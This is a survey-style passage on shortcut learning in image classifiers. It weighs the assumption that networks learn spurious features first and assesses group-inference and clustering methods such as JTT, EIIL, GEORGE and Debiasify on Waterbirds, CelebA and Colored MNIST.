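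Another source of outside information is an edit that should leave the class unchanged, such as a new background behind the same bird. Alavi's method tries many edits and looks for those that change a model's output. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, it flagged changes to the background and the watermark, but also an edit that swapped in a bird of the other class. The model's sensitivity therefore did not separate the shortcuts from the core feature. An audit that checked whether each edit preserved the bird's class then rejected the swap. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it. Unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used can also supply outside information.

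### The premise as the missing information

Defenders of the shortcut-first premise can accept the impossibility theorem and still argue that the premise supplies the information that the labels lack. If the feature a network learns first is never the core feature, colour cannot be the core feature in the digit example, and only one explanation of the data remains. Lin and colleagues themselves attribute the success of earlier methods to such built-in assumptions, but they want researchers to state them openly. Recent papers do so. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) acknowledges that some assumption is necessary when nothing is known about the shortcut, and gives early or easy learning as a typical example. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it trains a first model on CelebA for one epoch and uses its predictions as shortcut labels.

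This reply combines the claim that networks learn easy features first with the claim that the easy feature is usually not the one that defines the class. Theory and experiments support the first claim. No study of how networks learn can establish the second, because it depends on the task. A network learns colour before shape both when reading digits, where colour is irrelevant, and when sorting ripe fruit from unripe, where colour indicates ripeness.

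Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, try to make the reply precise. They divide examples by whether a first model classifies them correctly, then look for the part of the input that examples of the same class share across the division. They prove that this finds the core feature if the shortcut's relation to the class varies between environments and the core feature and the shortcut are never equally predictive. They write that these assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But both versions of the digit data satisfy them, since colour predicts the label better than shape in every environment, whichever is the core feature. The theorem avoids contradiction because it also assumes that the first model's correct and incorrect predictions separate the examples by the shortcut. This assumption is false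 if colour is the core feature and the first model relies on it.

Their experiments give the reply more support. On artificial graphs, the method raised accuracy from 51.4% to 76.4% when the shortcut was the stronger predictor, and from 77.3% to 84.3% when the core feature was clearly stronger. However, their four artificial datasets did not include a pair with the strengths of the shortcut and core feature swapped, so they did not test the counterexample directly.

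To make the reply convincing, defenders would have to measure how often the first feature learned is a shortcut. The tasks they use would need a core feature that people have established independently, and could not be ones selected because ordinary training fails on them. Defenders would also have to show either that the first model relies almost exclusively on the shortcut, as the guarantees for EIIL and SCILL require, or that a model that relies on both features still separates the examples into useful groups.

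Even a high success rate would not show that the premise holds for a particular dataset. A few labelled examples from the new setting could often show whether it does. In Lin and colleagues' test images where shape and colour disagree, the label matches shape 96% of the time if shape is the core feature, and colour 98% of the time if colour is. Group-labelled validation data also provide this information, so the success of a method that uses them to choose its settings does not show that the premise alone is enough to identify the shortcut.

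## What happens when the core feature is as easy as the shortcut, or easier

Defenders of the shortcut-first premise argue that a shortcut too weak to show in the first model's mistakes is also too weak to do harm. This can be tested in cases where the core feature is about as easy to learn as the shortcut, or easier. If the shortcut does no harm once it stops showing in the mistakes, failing to infer the groups doesn't matter. If it still does harm, some models will do badly on minority groups that the usual methods cannot find.

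### A worked example with three shortcut strengths

The following calculation is an illustration, not an experiment. A linear model has two inputs. The classes y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and the shortcut points to a class a that equals y in 95% of the examples. The core input u and the shortcut input v are

$$u=y+0.5\,z,\qquad v=b\,a,$$

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution and b sets the scale of the shortcut. A larger b makes the shortcut easier to learn but no more reliable.

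The model starts with both weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss. Each weight is then proportional to the average product of its input and the label. That average is 1 for the core input and b(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.9b for the shortcut. Leaving out the learning rate, the average margins are

$$\text{majority: } 1+0.9b^2,\qquad \text{minority: } 1-0.9b^2.$$

Within each group the margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model misclassifies the examples whose margin is negative.

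| Shortcut scale b | Average margin, majority | Average margin, minority | Majority misclassified | Minority misclassified (recall) | Minority share of the error set (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | −2.6 | almost none | almost all | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.007% | 42% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.225 | 0.775 | 0.7% | 6% | 31% |

At b = 2 the error set is almost exactly the minority, as the premise predicts. At b = 1 it contains less than half of the minority but hardly anything else, so a method such as JTT could still use it. But these minority examples are atypical, because the model gets them wrong only when noise has weakened their core input, which averages about 0.54 in the direction of the right class instead of 1.

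At b = 0.5 the model is still over eight times as likely to misclassify a minority example as a majority one. But there are nineteen times as many majority examples, so they make up more than two thirds of the error set. In all of the misclassified majority examples, noise has made the core input point to the wrong class. Repeating them in training would make the final model rely less on the core feature.

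Methods that rank examples by loss lose the signal more slowly. Flagging the 5% of examples with the lowest margins would find about 87% of the minority at b = 1, twice as much as looking at mistakes would. At b = 0.5 it would find only about 20%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The harm behaves differently. With unlimited data and enough training, the model approaches the best possible classifier for this distribution, which adds up the evidence from both inputs:

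$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid u,v)}{P(y=-1\mid u,v)}=8u+2.94\,a.$$

The 8 comes from the noise in the core input, and 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. The scale b does not appear because the model can compensate for a small input with a large weight. The fully trained model misclassifies 10.3% of the minority and 0.3% of the majority, whereas a model that used only the core input would misclassify 2.3% of each. After full training, the shortcut therefore does the same harm at all three values of b, even though the early mistakes barely identify the minority at b = 0.5.

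This harm depends on the core input being noisy. With half as much noise, the fully trained model would misclassify only about 0.01% of the minority, because the core input alone would nearly always be enough to identify the class.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines how a feature's reliability (predictivity) and ease of extraction (availability) together determine whether a network uses it. In the worked example, the shortcut's predictivity stays at 95% and b is its availability. The core feature is slightly more predictive, since the sign of u is right in 97.7% of the examples.

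To vary the two independently, Hermann and colleagues generated data from a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Each value is positive for most examples of one class and negative for most of the other. The network's input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the factors α set the availability of each feature. The researchers measured how much more closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same figure for the best possible classifier. They call the result the shortcut bias. The subtraction is needed because the best classifier may use the shortcut too, as in the worked example.

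The networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and they relied more on a sufficiently available shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones. The same pattern appeared in an image experiment where the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive.

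Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the shortcut is more available than the core feature, the network is biased towards it when

$$a_s\,\mu_s>a_c\,\mu_c.$$

Here a is a feature's availability and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the network favors the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. Linear networks don't have this bias. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the network's response, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. The condition therefore gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

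A shortcut can therefore do harm in two ways. First, it can add real information about the training labels when the core feature leaves some doubt, and then any method that minimizes the average loss should use it. This accounts for all of the final harm in the worked example. Second, a network can rely on a shortcut more than its information justifies because the shortcut is so available. The defenders' argument is sound for this second kind of harm, because high availability also makes the shortcut appear early, so the signal and the excess reliance shrink together as availability falls. The harm from predictivity can remain even then.

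The usual experiments contain little of that second kind of harm, because their core features almost fully determine the class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes one of the most canonical cases as a core feature that is perfectly informative in the training set but harder to learn than an imperfect shortcut. Likewise, digits did no harm when Nam and colleagues trained networks to name colours, because the colour determined the class and the digit added no information.

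In Waterbirds, the background appears to be easier to learn than the bird, so group inference should work. Hermann and colleagues sampled images from the dataset so that the bird indicated the class 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the two didn't match fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy again. This suggests that most of the harm comes from how easily the model learns the background.

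Harm from availability can also fade during training. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, where the core feature fully determines the class, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly if the minority share was large enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the assumption that shortcuts are learned faster "tenuous", but they too study a shortcut that is much easier than the core feature.

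### Colored MNIST with fewer wrong labels

Creager and colleagues varied how well a core feature predicts the label while leaving the shortcut unchanged. In the two-class Colored MNIST, they normally flip a quarter of the labels at random, so shape agrees with the label in only 75% of the training images, against 85% for colour. They varied the share of flipped labels and ran EIIL followed by IRM.

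| Labels flipped | Shape agrees with the label | Result of EIIL followed by IRM |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | Less than 80% | As good as IRM with the original sources, or better |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | Better than ordinary training, worse than IRM with the original sources |
| Less than 10% | More than 90% | Fails, while ordinary training does well |

With few flipped labels, the ordinary model learns shape, and dividing the data by its mistakes makes shape look like the unreliable feature. Creager and colleagues replaced this model with a hand-written rule that looked only at colour, and EIIL then did well at every level of label noise, which confirmed that the model had caused the problem.

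The results at the lowest noise levels partly support the defenders, since ordinary training does well exactly where EIIL stops working. But applying EIIL there turns a good model into a bad one, so someone who used it as a precaution would be worse off.

Between 10% and 20%, ordinary training still suffers from the shortcut, and the inferred environments recover some of the loss but less than the original sources do. Trained networks evidently pass through a range in which they use both colour and shape, although in principle the switch from colour to shape should be abrupt. When each of two features only indicates one class or the other, the best classifier follows the more reliable one, and shape becomes more reliable than colour at 15%.

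A first model that exaggerates the shortcut does better in some of these cases. When Pezeshki and colleagues made shape, the core feature, more predictive than colour, colour still harmed ordinary training. XRM repaired most of the damage because colour was still the more available feature.

### Weak shortcuts and the few images that teach them

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, looked for harmful shortcuts that don't stand out. They trained networks to tell men from women in CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. These networks often misclassified women with glasses, while networks trained on data in which no men wore glasses recognised them well.

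Mulchandani and Kim tested whether a first model's accuracy would reveal the shortcut. They trained the model with strong weight decay, as some group inference methods do. After one or two epochs, its accuracy was too similar on images with and without glasses to tell the two groups apart, even when half of the men wore glasses. The same check worked on the usual CelebA task, in which the class is hair colour.

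Glasses are easy to see and, in these training data, always indicate a man, but they are a weak feature because many of the men don't wear them. If the classes were equally large, a rule that calls everyone with glasses a man and everyone else a woman would be right in only 55% of the images when a tenth of the men wear glasses, and in 75% when half of them do. Mulchandani and Kim treat a feature's frequency, its size and position in the image, and its noisiness as parts of one "difficulty", so their results do not separate availability from predictivity.

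In a more controlled experiment, they drew a line through the middle of some CIFAR-10 images of one class. At test time they drew it on all images of another class and counted how many of these the network assigned to the first class. They compared a strong line with one only slightly stronger than the core feature:

| Line in the training images | Test images misclassified because of the line | Where the images with the line fall when sorted by difficulty |
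|---|---|---|
| Much stronger than the core feature | 58.0% | Almost all in the easier half |
| Slightly stronger than the core feature | 13.8% | Evenly spread |

The harm fell by about three quarters, but the difference in difficulty disappeared. Defenders of the premise need this comparison to support them, but it counts against them, although the undetected harm is much smaller than the harm from the strong line.

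Mulchandani and Kim then asked which training images caused the network to use the line. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and scored how hard each object was to recognise by how far the network's early predictions were from the correct label. They then drew the line on 100 images, which is 2% of one class and 0.2% of the training set.

When the line appeared in the 100 easiest images, the network picked it up in the first few epochs but later learned to ignore it, and misclassified almost no test images because of it. When the line appeared in the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified nearly all the test images. Narrow and wide lines both had this effect. Between these two extremes, the harm increased more than proportionally with the difficulty of the images.

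The line reduces the loss more on hard images than on easy ones, because an easy image leaves little loss once the network recognises the object. The shortcut in the worked example is likewise most useful when the core input is ambiguous. Because the core feature is easier in some images than in others, an average over the dataset can hide the images that cause the harm. The result for the easiest images also shows that a network can learn a shortcut early without being harmed by it later.

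These findings suggest a remedy that is nearly the reverse of JTT. Removing a small number of the hardest images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the easier ones did not help. When nobody knows which images contain the shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim remove the same share of the hardest images from every class. This reduced the harm on CelebA and on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with naturally occurring shortcuts. Networks confuse dog sleds with skis in Hard ImageNet, for example, because both appear with snow, trees and people.

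On Waterbirds, removing the hardest images would mostly remove the minority groups and make the model worse. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used the true group labels and removed images with birds that were hard to recognize only from the groups that follow the shortcut, which gave 90.9% worst-group accuracy. The choice between repeating hard examples and deleting them depends on whether the shortcut is much stronger than the core feature, which users who have not identified the shortcut will rarely know.

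Fazla and Hashemi combine the two remedies. Their method first selects the examples on which a shortcut-following model has high losses, then fills any remaining places with examples that follow the shortcut. If the selection is large enough, it fills those places only with examples whose core features are easy, because those with hard core features would teach the network the shortcut.

The pruning experiments are limited as evidence against group inference because no training image showed a woman with glasses and no image from another class contained the line. Even perfect group labels would have given JTT no such examples to repeat. The study shows that a first model can miss a harmful shortcut, but not that finding the minority groups would have repaired the damage.

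### ImageNet backgrounds

Pezeshki and colleagues' results on ImageNetBG, a set of photographs for testing reliance on backgrounds, look like a natural case of a harmless shortcut. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.3% without group labels and 78.2% with either human labels or the groups from XRM. With three other ways of training the final model, the scores stayed between 77.2% and 79.5%, and runs of the same method varied by about as much. By contrast, on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, human labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 72.5% to 80.3%.

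The design of ImageNetBG could also explain why group labels are of little use there, even if networks find the objects harder to recognise than the backgrounds. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose experimental protocol Pezeshki and colleagues followed, lists no annotated background attribute for the dataset's 183,006 training images. It classifies the dataset's difficulty as attribute generalization, meaning that the test images contain attribute values missing from the training data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) also lists no attribute and describes the task as coping with backgrounds that differ from those seen in training.

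Reweighting training images cannot add backgrounds that none of them contain. Pezeshki and colleagues list two environments for the dataset, but dividing the training images would be of limited help whichever feature the network learned first. The flat scores are therefore equally weak evidence for an easy core feature and for a harmful hidden shortcut.

Recent benchmarks do not show what happens when the core feature is as easy to learn as the shortcut, or easier. In 2026, Fazla and Hashemi tested their method on Waterbirds, Colored MNIST, MetaShift and a version of UrbanCars, but none of these tests establishes that the core feature is learned first. Mulchandani and Kim come closest by using weak shortcuts, but they describe the line used as the shortcut in their weaker setting as slightly stronger than the core feature.

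### Which view each case supports

When the shortcut is much easier than the core feature, the evidence supports the assumption that the shortcut is learned first. The network's early mistakes indicate which examples belong to minority groups, and its overreliance on the shortcut causes most of the harm.

When the two features are similarly easy to learn, the critics have the better case. The model's mistakes then identify only some of the minority examples, even though the shortcut still does damage. The weak line and the middle range of label noise both show this, and the results on staircase functions and SpuCoSun agree. The methods do not all fail at the same point, though. Losses can still identify many minority examples that the model classifies correctly, and an amplified first model can bring out a shortcut that remains more available than the core feature.

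When the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, the shortcut's effect depends largely on how fully the core feature determines the class. If it does so completely, the shortcut adds little and ordinary training does well. Defenders of the assumption are then right that there is little to repair, but a method built on the assumption may suppress the core feature, and nobody can detect that error from the training data alone. If the core feature is noisy, or hard to recognise in some examples, a shortcut can do harm that is barely visible in the model's early mistakes.

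The evidence for this last possibility is still thin. It consists of a simple calculation and experiments in which a whole group was missing. A better test would use natural images from every group, including some whose core feature is hard to make out. Researchers would need to measure which feature the network learns first before they measured the harm.

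## Whether clustering a model's features finds the shortcut

When the shortcut is only slightly easier to learn than the core feature, a first model's mistakes can include few of the minority examples. Some methods therefore use the model's features, the numbers its layers compute before it predicts a class. A model may classify a waterbird on land correctly and still compute different features for it than for waterbirds on water. Clustering could then separate the two groups even if the model made no mistakes. SPARE clusters the model's outputs early in training for a similar reason.

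Clustering assumes that the shortcut is one of the main differences between examples of the same class, instead of assuming that the model gets minority examples wrong.

### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed the clustering method GEORGE. It works as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM.
2. Take the features from its last layer before the output and compress them to fewer dimensions, usually with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar examples close together.
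3. Cluster the compressed features separately within each class.
4. Choose the number of clusters by silhouette analysis, then divide the clusters further to find small ones that the first pass missed, and discard divisions that look spurious.
5. Train a final model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the saved version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that groups must be separable to some degree if the model does worse on one of them. If two groups of the same class had identical feature distributions, the output layer would treat them alike, and the model would be equally accurate on both. This argument is correct, but it guarantees a difference only in the direction that the output layer uses, and the model's losses already show that difference. It is also of little use for a model that has fitted every training image,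 because such a model has no accuracy gap on the training set.

The researchers also tested GEORGE on two datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. One contains handwritten digits, which the model sorts into 0–4 and 5–9, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s. The other, ISIC, contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. A coloured patch appears in 48% of the benign images, and a model can use it as a shortcut. The table shows how well the best-matching cluster recovered each group on which ordinary training did poorly.

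| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

The clusters reached these values in every run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the biopsied lesions (70%). On Waterbirds, the figures imply that the two clusters held about 790 images, including about 220 of the 240 minority images. They held nearly twice as many minority images as JTT's error set, but also far more majority images. On CelebA, the cluster for blond men held about 8,700 images, of which only about 1,200 showed men.

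The next table gives the results on the worst group. For the lesions, the score is the probability that the model ranks a malignant image above a benign one from the group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| Lesions without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 |

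GEORGE failed on the skin lesions, but the clusters were probably not the cause, because even group DRO with the true groups scored only 0.923 and 0.875. The clusters were still useful because they often separated out the lesions that doctors had found hard to diagnose, even though the method had no information about biopsies. The model also did worst on these images.

On CelebA, the clusters do seem to be the problem, since group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the first model's features with those of BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs. The best cluster then had 93% precision and 68% recall, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. BiT had not learned to predict hair colour from these images, so this success does not depend on a first model learning gender before hair colour. But on the other datasets, the first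 model's features worked better than BiT's.

GEORGE scored 76.2% on Waterbirds and JTT scored 86.7%, but Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on group-labelled validation data. When Sohoni and colleagues used such labels to choose which saved version of the final model to keep, GEORGE reached 83.8%.

### Shallow layers and pretrained networks

Later layers may discard information that earlier ones contain. Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasify*, trained a network to predict attributes such as blond hair, froze it, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict gender from each layer's features. The classifier's accuracy generally fell with depth, so they clustered features from the second of the network's four blocks of layers instead of the last.

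Debiasify first trains the network for a few epochs and then applies k-means within each class. This algorithm divides examples into k clusters so that the squared distances from each example to its cluster's average are as small as possible. The method increases k until the average variance within the clusters falls below a chosen limit, which gave eight clusters per class on CelebA and Waterbirds. It then trains the network further with an added penalty,

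$$\sum_{y}\sum_{k}D^2(P_y,P_{k,y}),$$

where P_y is the distribution of class y's features in the last block, P_{k,y} is the distribution of cluster k's features in the second block, and D measures the distance between them. The penalty pulls all clusters of a class towards the same distribution, so the shallow features should carry less information about what distinguished the clusters.

Bayasi and colleagues compared methods on nine CelebA tasks, such as recognising necklaces or wavy hair, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy averaged 43.0% for ordinary training, 59.2% for GEORGE, 71.6% for group DRO with the true groups and 81.1% for Debiasify. On Waterbirds, Debiasify raised worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 87.8%.

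These scores do not show that the clusters match the shortcut. When Bayasi and colleagues removed the clustering penalty and kept the rest of the method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 83.3%, so about 10 of the 14.4 points gained did not come from clustering. On the necklace task, 54 of the 58 points remained without the penalty. The choice of layer also mattered little, since clustering the third block instead of the second gave 86.4% on Waterbirds.

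Measuring the clusters themselves is more informative. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clustered features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and measured the clusters' purity, which is the share of images whose shortcut value is the most common one in their cluster. Purity needs a baseline, because a single cluster for each class is already fairly pure when the shortcut is common. The last column gives that baseline, calculated from the group sizes in the paper.

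| Dataset | Number of clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The CelebA clusters follow gender closely. On Waterbirds, clustering grouped 6.3% of the images with the wrong background, compared with 14% for the baseline. On MetaShift, where the shortcut is an object such as a sofa or a bicycle, clustering added little, even though purity tends to rise with the number of clusters. Differences within a class, such as breed or pose, may have competed with the background. Luo and colleagues instead suggest visual differences between cats and dogs, but that explanation is less likely because they clustered each class separately.

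Waterbirds images with similar features also tend to share a background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Fazla and Hashemi, shows pairs of images with very similar features, both in a network trained on Waterbirds and in CLIP. The paired images had similar backgrounds even when the birds looked quite different. This supports clustering on that dataset, but the pairs are selected examples, not a count over all images.

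### When other differences are larger

A shortcut can be present in the features and still not determine the clusters. Suppose a class splits into two parts with shares m and 1 − m, and the average features of the two parts are a distance D apart. Dividing the class this way reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by

$$m(1-m)D^2.$$

Separating a minority of 5% reduces the squared distance by 0.0475D². If half of the birds are flying and half are perched, dividing them by pose reduces it by 0.25D², where D is now the distance between the poses. With two clusters, k-means will therefore split the birds by pose unless the two backgrounds are at least about 2.3 times as far apart as the two poses.

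The difficulty varies between classes in the same dataset. In CelebA, women make up 52% of the non-blond people, so a split by gender is at almost no disadvantage against any other even division. Men make up only 6% of the blond people, so clustering will split them by gender only if gender creates a difference about 2.2 times as large as an even division does. Clustering is therefore least likely to find the blond men, who are the group it most needs to find.

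This matches what happened in practice. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so GEORGE divides its clusters further. In Debiasify, worst-group accuracy on the double-chin task rose from 72.1% with two clusters per class to 83.1% with sixteen. Two clusters would have been enough if k-means had divided each class by gender.

Sohoni and colleagues found that using too many clusters gives an unstable and overly pessimistic picture of the worst group. Luo and colleagues, who generate extra training images for rare clusters, acknowledge that some of those clusters may reflect pose or lighting. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) gives an artificial example with two correlated attributes, in which clustering by the first split one true group in two along the second. Alternating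 between clustering and separating the attributes eventually recovered the true groups, but the researchers had designed those groups to be far apart.

Very small minority groups make clustering even harder. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a method that clusters heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. They report that the method performed poorly with this severe imbalance and with complex shortcuts. Gender was especially difficult because a network can infer it from many smaller cues, such as beards, makeup and chin shape, which do not form one clear cluster.

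One can avoid competition from pose by comparing each example with the averages of both classes. If flying birds are equally common among waterbirds and landbirds, pose has no effect on which average is closer. *Let Samples Speak* uses this comparison and assigns an example to the minority if it lies closer to the wrong class's average. In its theoretical model, the core feature has size 1, the shortcut has size B and the correlation strength is ρ. The comparison separates the groups if

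$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1.$$

At a correlation strength of 95%, B must exceed about 1.05. The same condition determines whether a linear model starting from zero misclassifies the average minority example after one step of gradient descent. The paper criticises other methods for assuming that simple features are shortcuts, but its own method works only when the shortcut is stronger than the core feature. It acknowledges that weaker shortcuts may limit the method. The method scores highly on standard benchmarks, with worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA.

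### Four points that hide the background

Clustering can also fail because of how a network encodes the shortcut. Researchers often test for a property with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the property from frozen features. If the probe succeeds, the property is linearly recoverable. But a network can contain all the information about a property without making it linearly recoverable.

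Suppose a network has only two features, each +1 or −1. The first, h₁, records the bird, and the second, h₂, records whether the bird and background match. The four groups then form a square:

| | h₁ = −1 | h₁ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| **h₂ = +1** | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
| **h₂ = −1** | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |

The two groups with land backgrounds are at opposite corners, and so are the two with water backgrounds. This is an XOR arrangement, so neither feature alone reveals the background. If the two classes are equally common, k-means and a linear probe for the background give these results:

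| Procedure | All four groups equally common | Background matches in 95% of images |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, two clusters for all images | Divides by bird or by match | Divides by bird |
| k-means, two clusters within each class | Finds the four groups | Finds the four groups |
| Linear probe for the background | 50% accuracy | 95% accuracy, with every minority image wrong |

When k-means splits all the images into two clusters, it does not divide them by background, whether the four groups are equally common or the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Dividing by background would put opposite corners of the square in the same cluster. If the groups are equally common, both clusters would then have their average at the centre of the square, so the division would not reduce the average squared distance to the cluster average. With 95% matching, it would reduce that distance by 0.81,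 but dividing by bird reduces it by 1. The probe's 95% accuracy is misleading because the probe detects the bird and predicts the background that usually goes with it. Testing the probe on equally large groups would reveal this.

Clustering within each class solves the problem, because only h₂ varies once the class is fixed. GEORGE, Debiasify and SAGE all do this. For them to fail, the network would have to combine the shortcut with something other than the class. For example, h₁ could be +1 for flying birds and −1 for perched ones, while h₂ equals h₁ if the background is water and −h₁ if it is land. Suppose half of the waterbirds are flying, and 5% of both the flying and the perched waterbirds are on land. With two clusters, k-means separates flying from perched waterbirds, and each cluster still has 5% of its birds on land. A linear probe trained on these waterbirds predicts water for all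 of them. Four clusters would separate the backgrounds but split the birds on land between two clusters, each with 2.5% of the class.

### How networks store the two features

Experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel in *Complexity Matters* suggest that networks often use different neurons for the shortcut and the core feature. In networks trained on Boolean functions, some neurons had their largest weights on the shortcut's inputs, and almost all of these kept responding to it. Other neurons gradually developed large weights on the core feature's inputs. For image networks, the researchers retrained the output layer twice, once to predict each feature, and found very few neurons with large weights both times.

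If each feature has its own neurons, a linear probe can usually read it, and XOR arrangements should be uncommon. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also found that when the correlation was strong, the shortcut remained linearly recoverable long after the network had learned the core feature. Someone could then cluster the features late in training, when the model no longer makes useful mistakes. But when the correlation strength was about 60%, the shortcut faded from the features as the network learned the core feature.

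The experiments may exaggerate how separate the two sets of neurons are, because their artificial inputs keep the core feature and the shortcut in different places. Gender and hair colour are less clearly separated in a photograph of a face. Qiu, Kuang and Goel acknowledge this limitation and have not proved that the neurons stay separate.

Race in chest X-rays is a natural example of information that is present in a model's features but hard to recover. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested whether a patient's race could be predicted from several models' features. Predictions based on the most similar X-rays were close to random for almost all the models, and linear probes failed for some, but a small nonlinear network succeeded. If similar X-rays do not tend to come from patients of the same race, clustering is unlikely to group them by race either.

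Some training methods are also designed to create this situation. *FairSplit* (2026) divides features into two parts so that one part reveals little about a sensitive attribute such as gender. With frozen CLIP features, a linear probe recovered the attribute from that part with only 50–64% accuracy, where 50% is chance for an attribute with two values. A nonlinear probe still recovered it in every test.

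A model does not necessarily use every property that its features contain. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that finding gender in a hair-colour classifier's features with a probe does not show that the classifier uses it. Likewise, a cluster may reflect an attribute that does not affect the model's predictions.

### Choosing among the clusters

Clustering does not label the groups it finds, even when they are clean. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) applied k-means to the features of a network that predicted hair colour on CelebA. The clusters followed attributes such as gender, age and beards. Any of these could be a shortcut, and clustering alone cannot show which is harmful.

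Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, address this problem without clustering. They train a classifier on the features to produce a guess â of the shortcut, using a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. The classifier maximizes

$$I(y;\hat a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big).$$

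The first term measures how much the guess reveals about the class y in the training data. The second measures how much the relation between guess and class differs between the two datasets, and γ sets its weight. In practice, Han and Zou replace the first term with an ordinary classification loss. They also have a version for comparison data without class labels.

In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with only 22% in the validation set. A guess based on the background therefore scores well on both terms. A guess based on the bird gains nothing from the second term, because its relation to the class is the same in both sets. Han and Zou report more precise and more complete groups than earlier inference methods produced.

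Unevenly resampling the training set, which Han and Zou offer as a way to get comparison data without assumptions, adds no information about which feature is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues' impossibility argument therefore still applies, unless the core feature fully determines the class, as Han and Zou assume. A validation set from a different setting does add information, if the core feature predicts the class equally well in both settings.

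## Small minority groups that the first model memorizes

A network that learns the shortcut first can still memorize the minority examples later, which empties the error set. This is most likely with small groups, because a few dozen exceptions are easy to memorize.

### How the 56 waterbirds on land leave the error set

Sagawa and colleagues trained three ordinary models on Waterbirds, each fitting the training images to a different degree. The table combines the models' accuracies with the error set that Liu and colleagues used for JTT. Recall and precision here refer only to the 56 waterbirds on land.

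| First model | Waterbirds on land misclassified | All images misclassified | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 52 | about 660 | 93% | 8% |
| JTT's first model | 49 | about 257 | 88% | 19% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 36 | about 115 | 64% | 31% |
| Trained until it fits everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

These are separate models, not stages of one run, but they show the usual trade-off between precision and recall. A closer fit removes waterbirds on land from the error set, which lowers recall, but it removes majority images even faster, which raises precision.

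Precision can also fall if the last examples the network fits come from the majority. Suppose annotators had labelled 40 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds. The network might fit the real waterbirds first, because they share features such as bill shape. Precision would be 57% with 52 real waterbirds and all 40 mislabelled landbirds in the error set, 33% with 20 and 40 left, and 13% with 5 and 35. Correctly labelled but unusual majority images could have the same effect.

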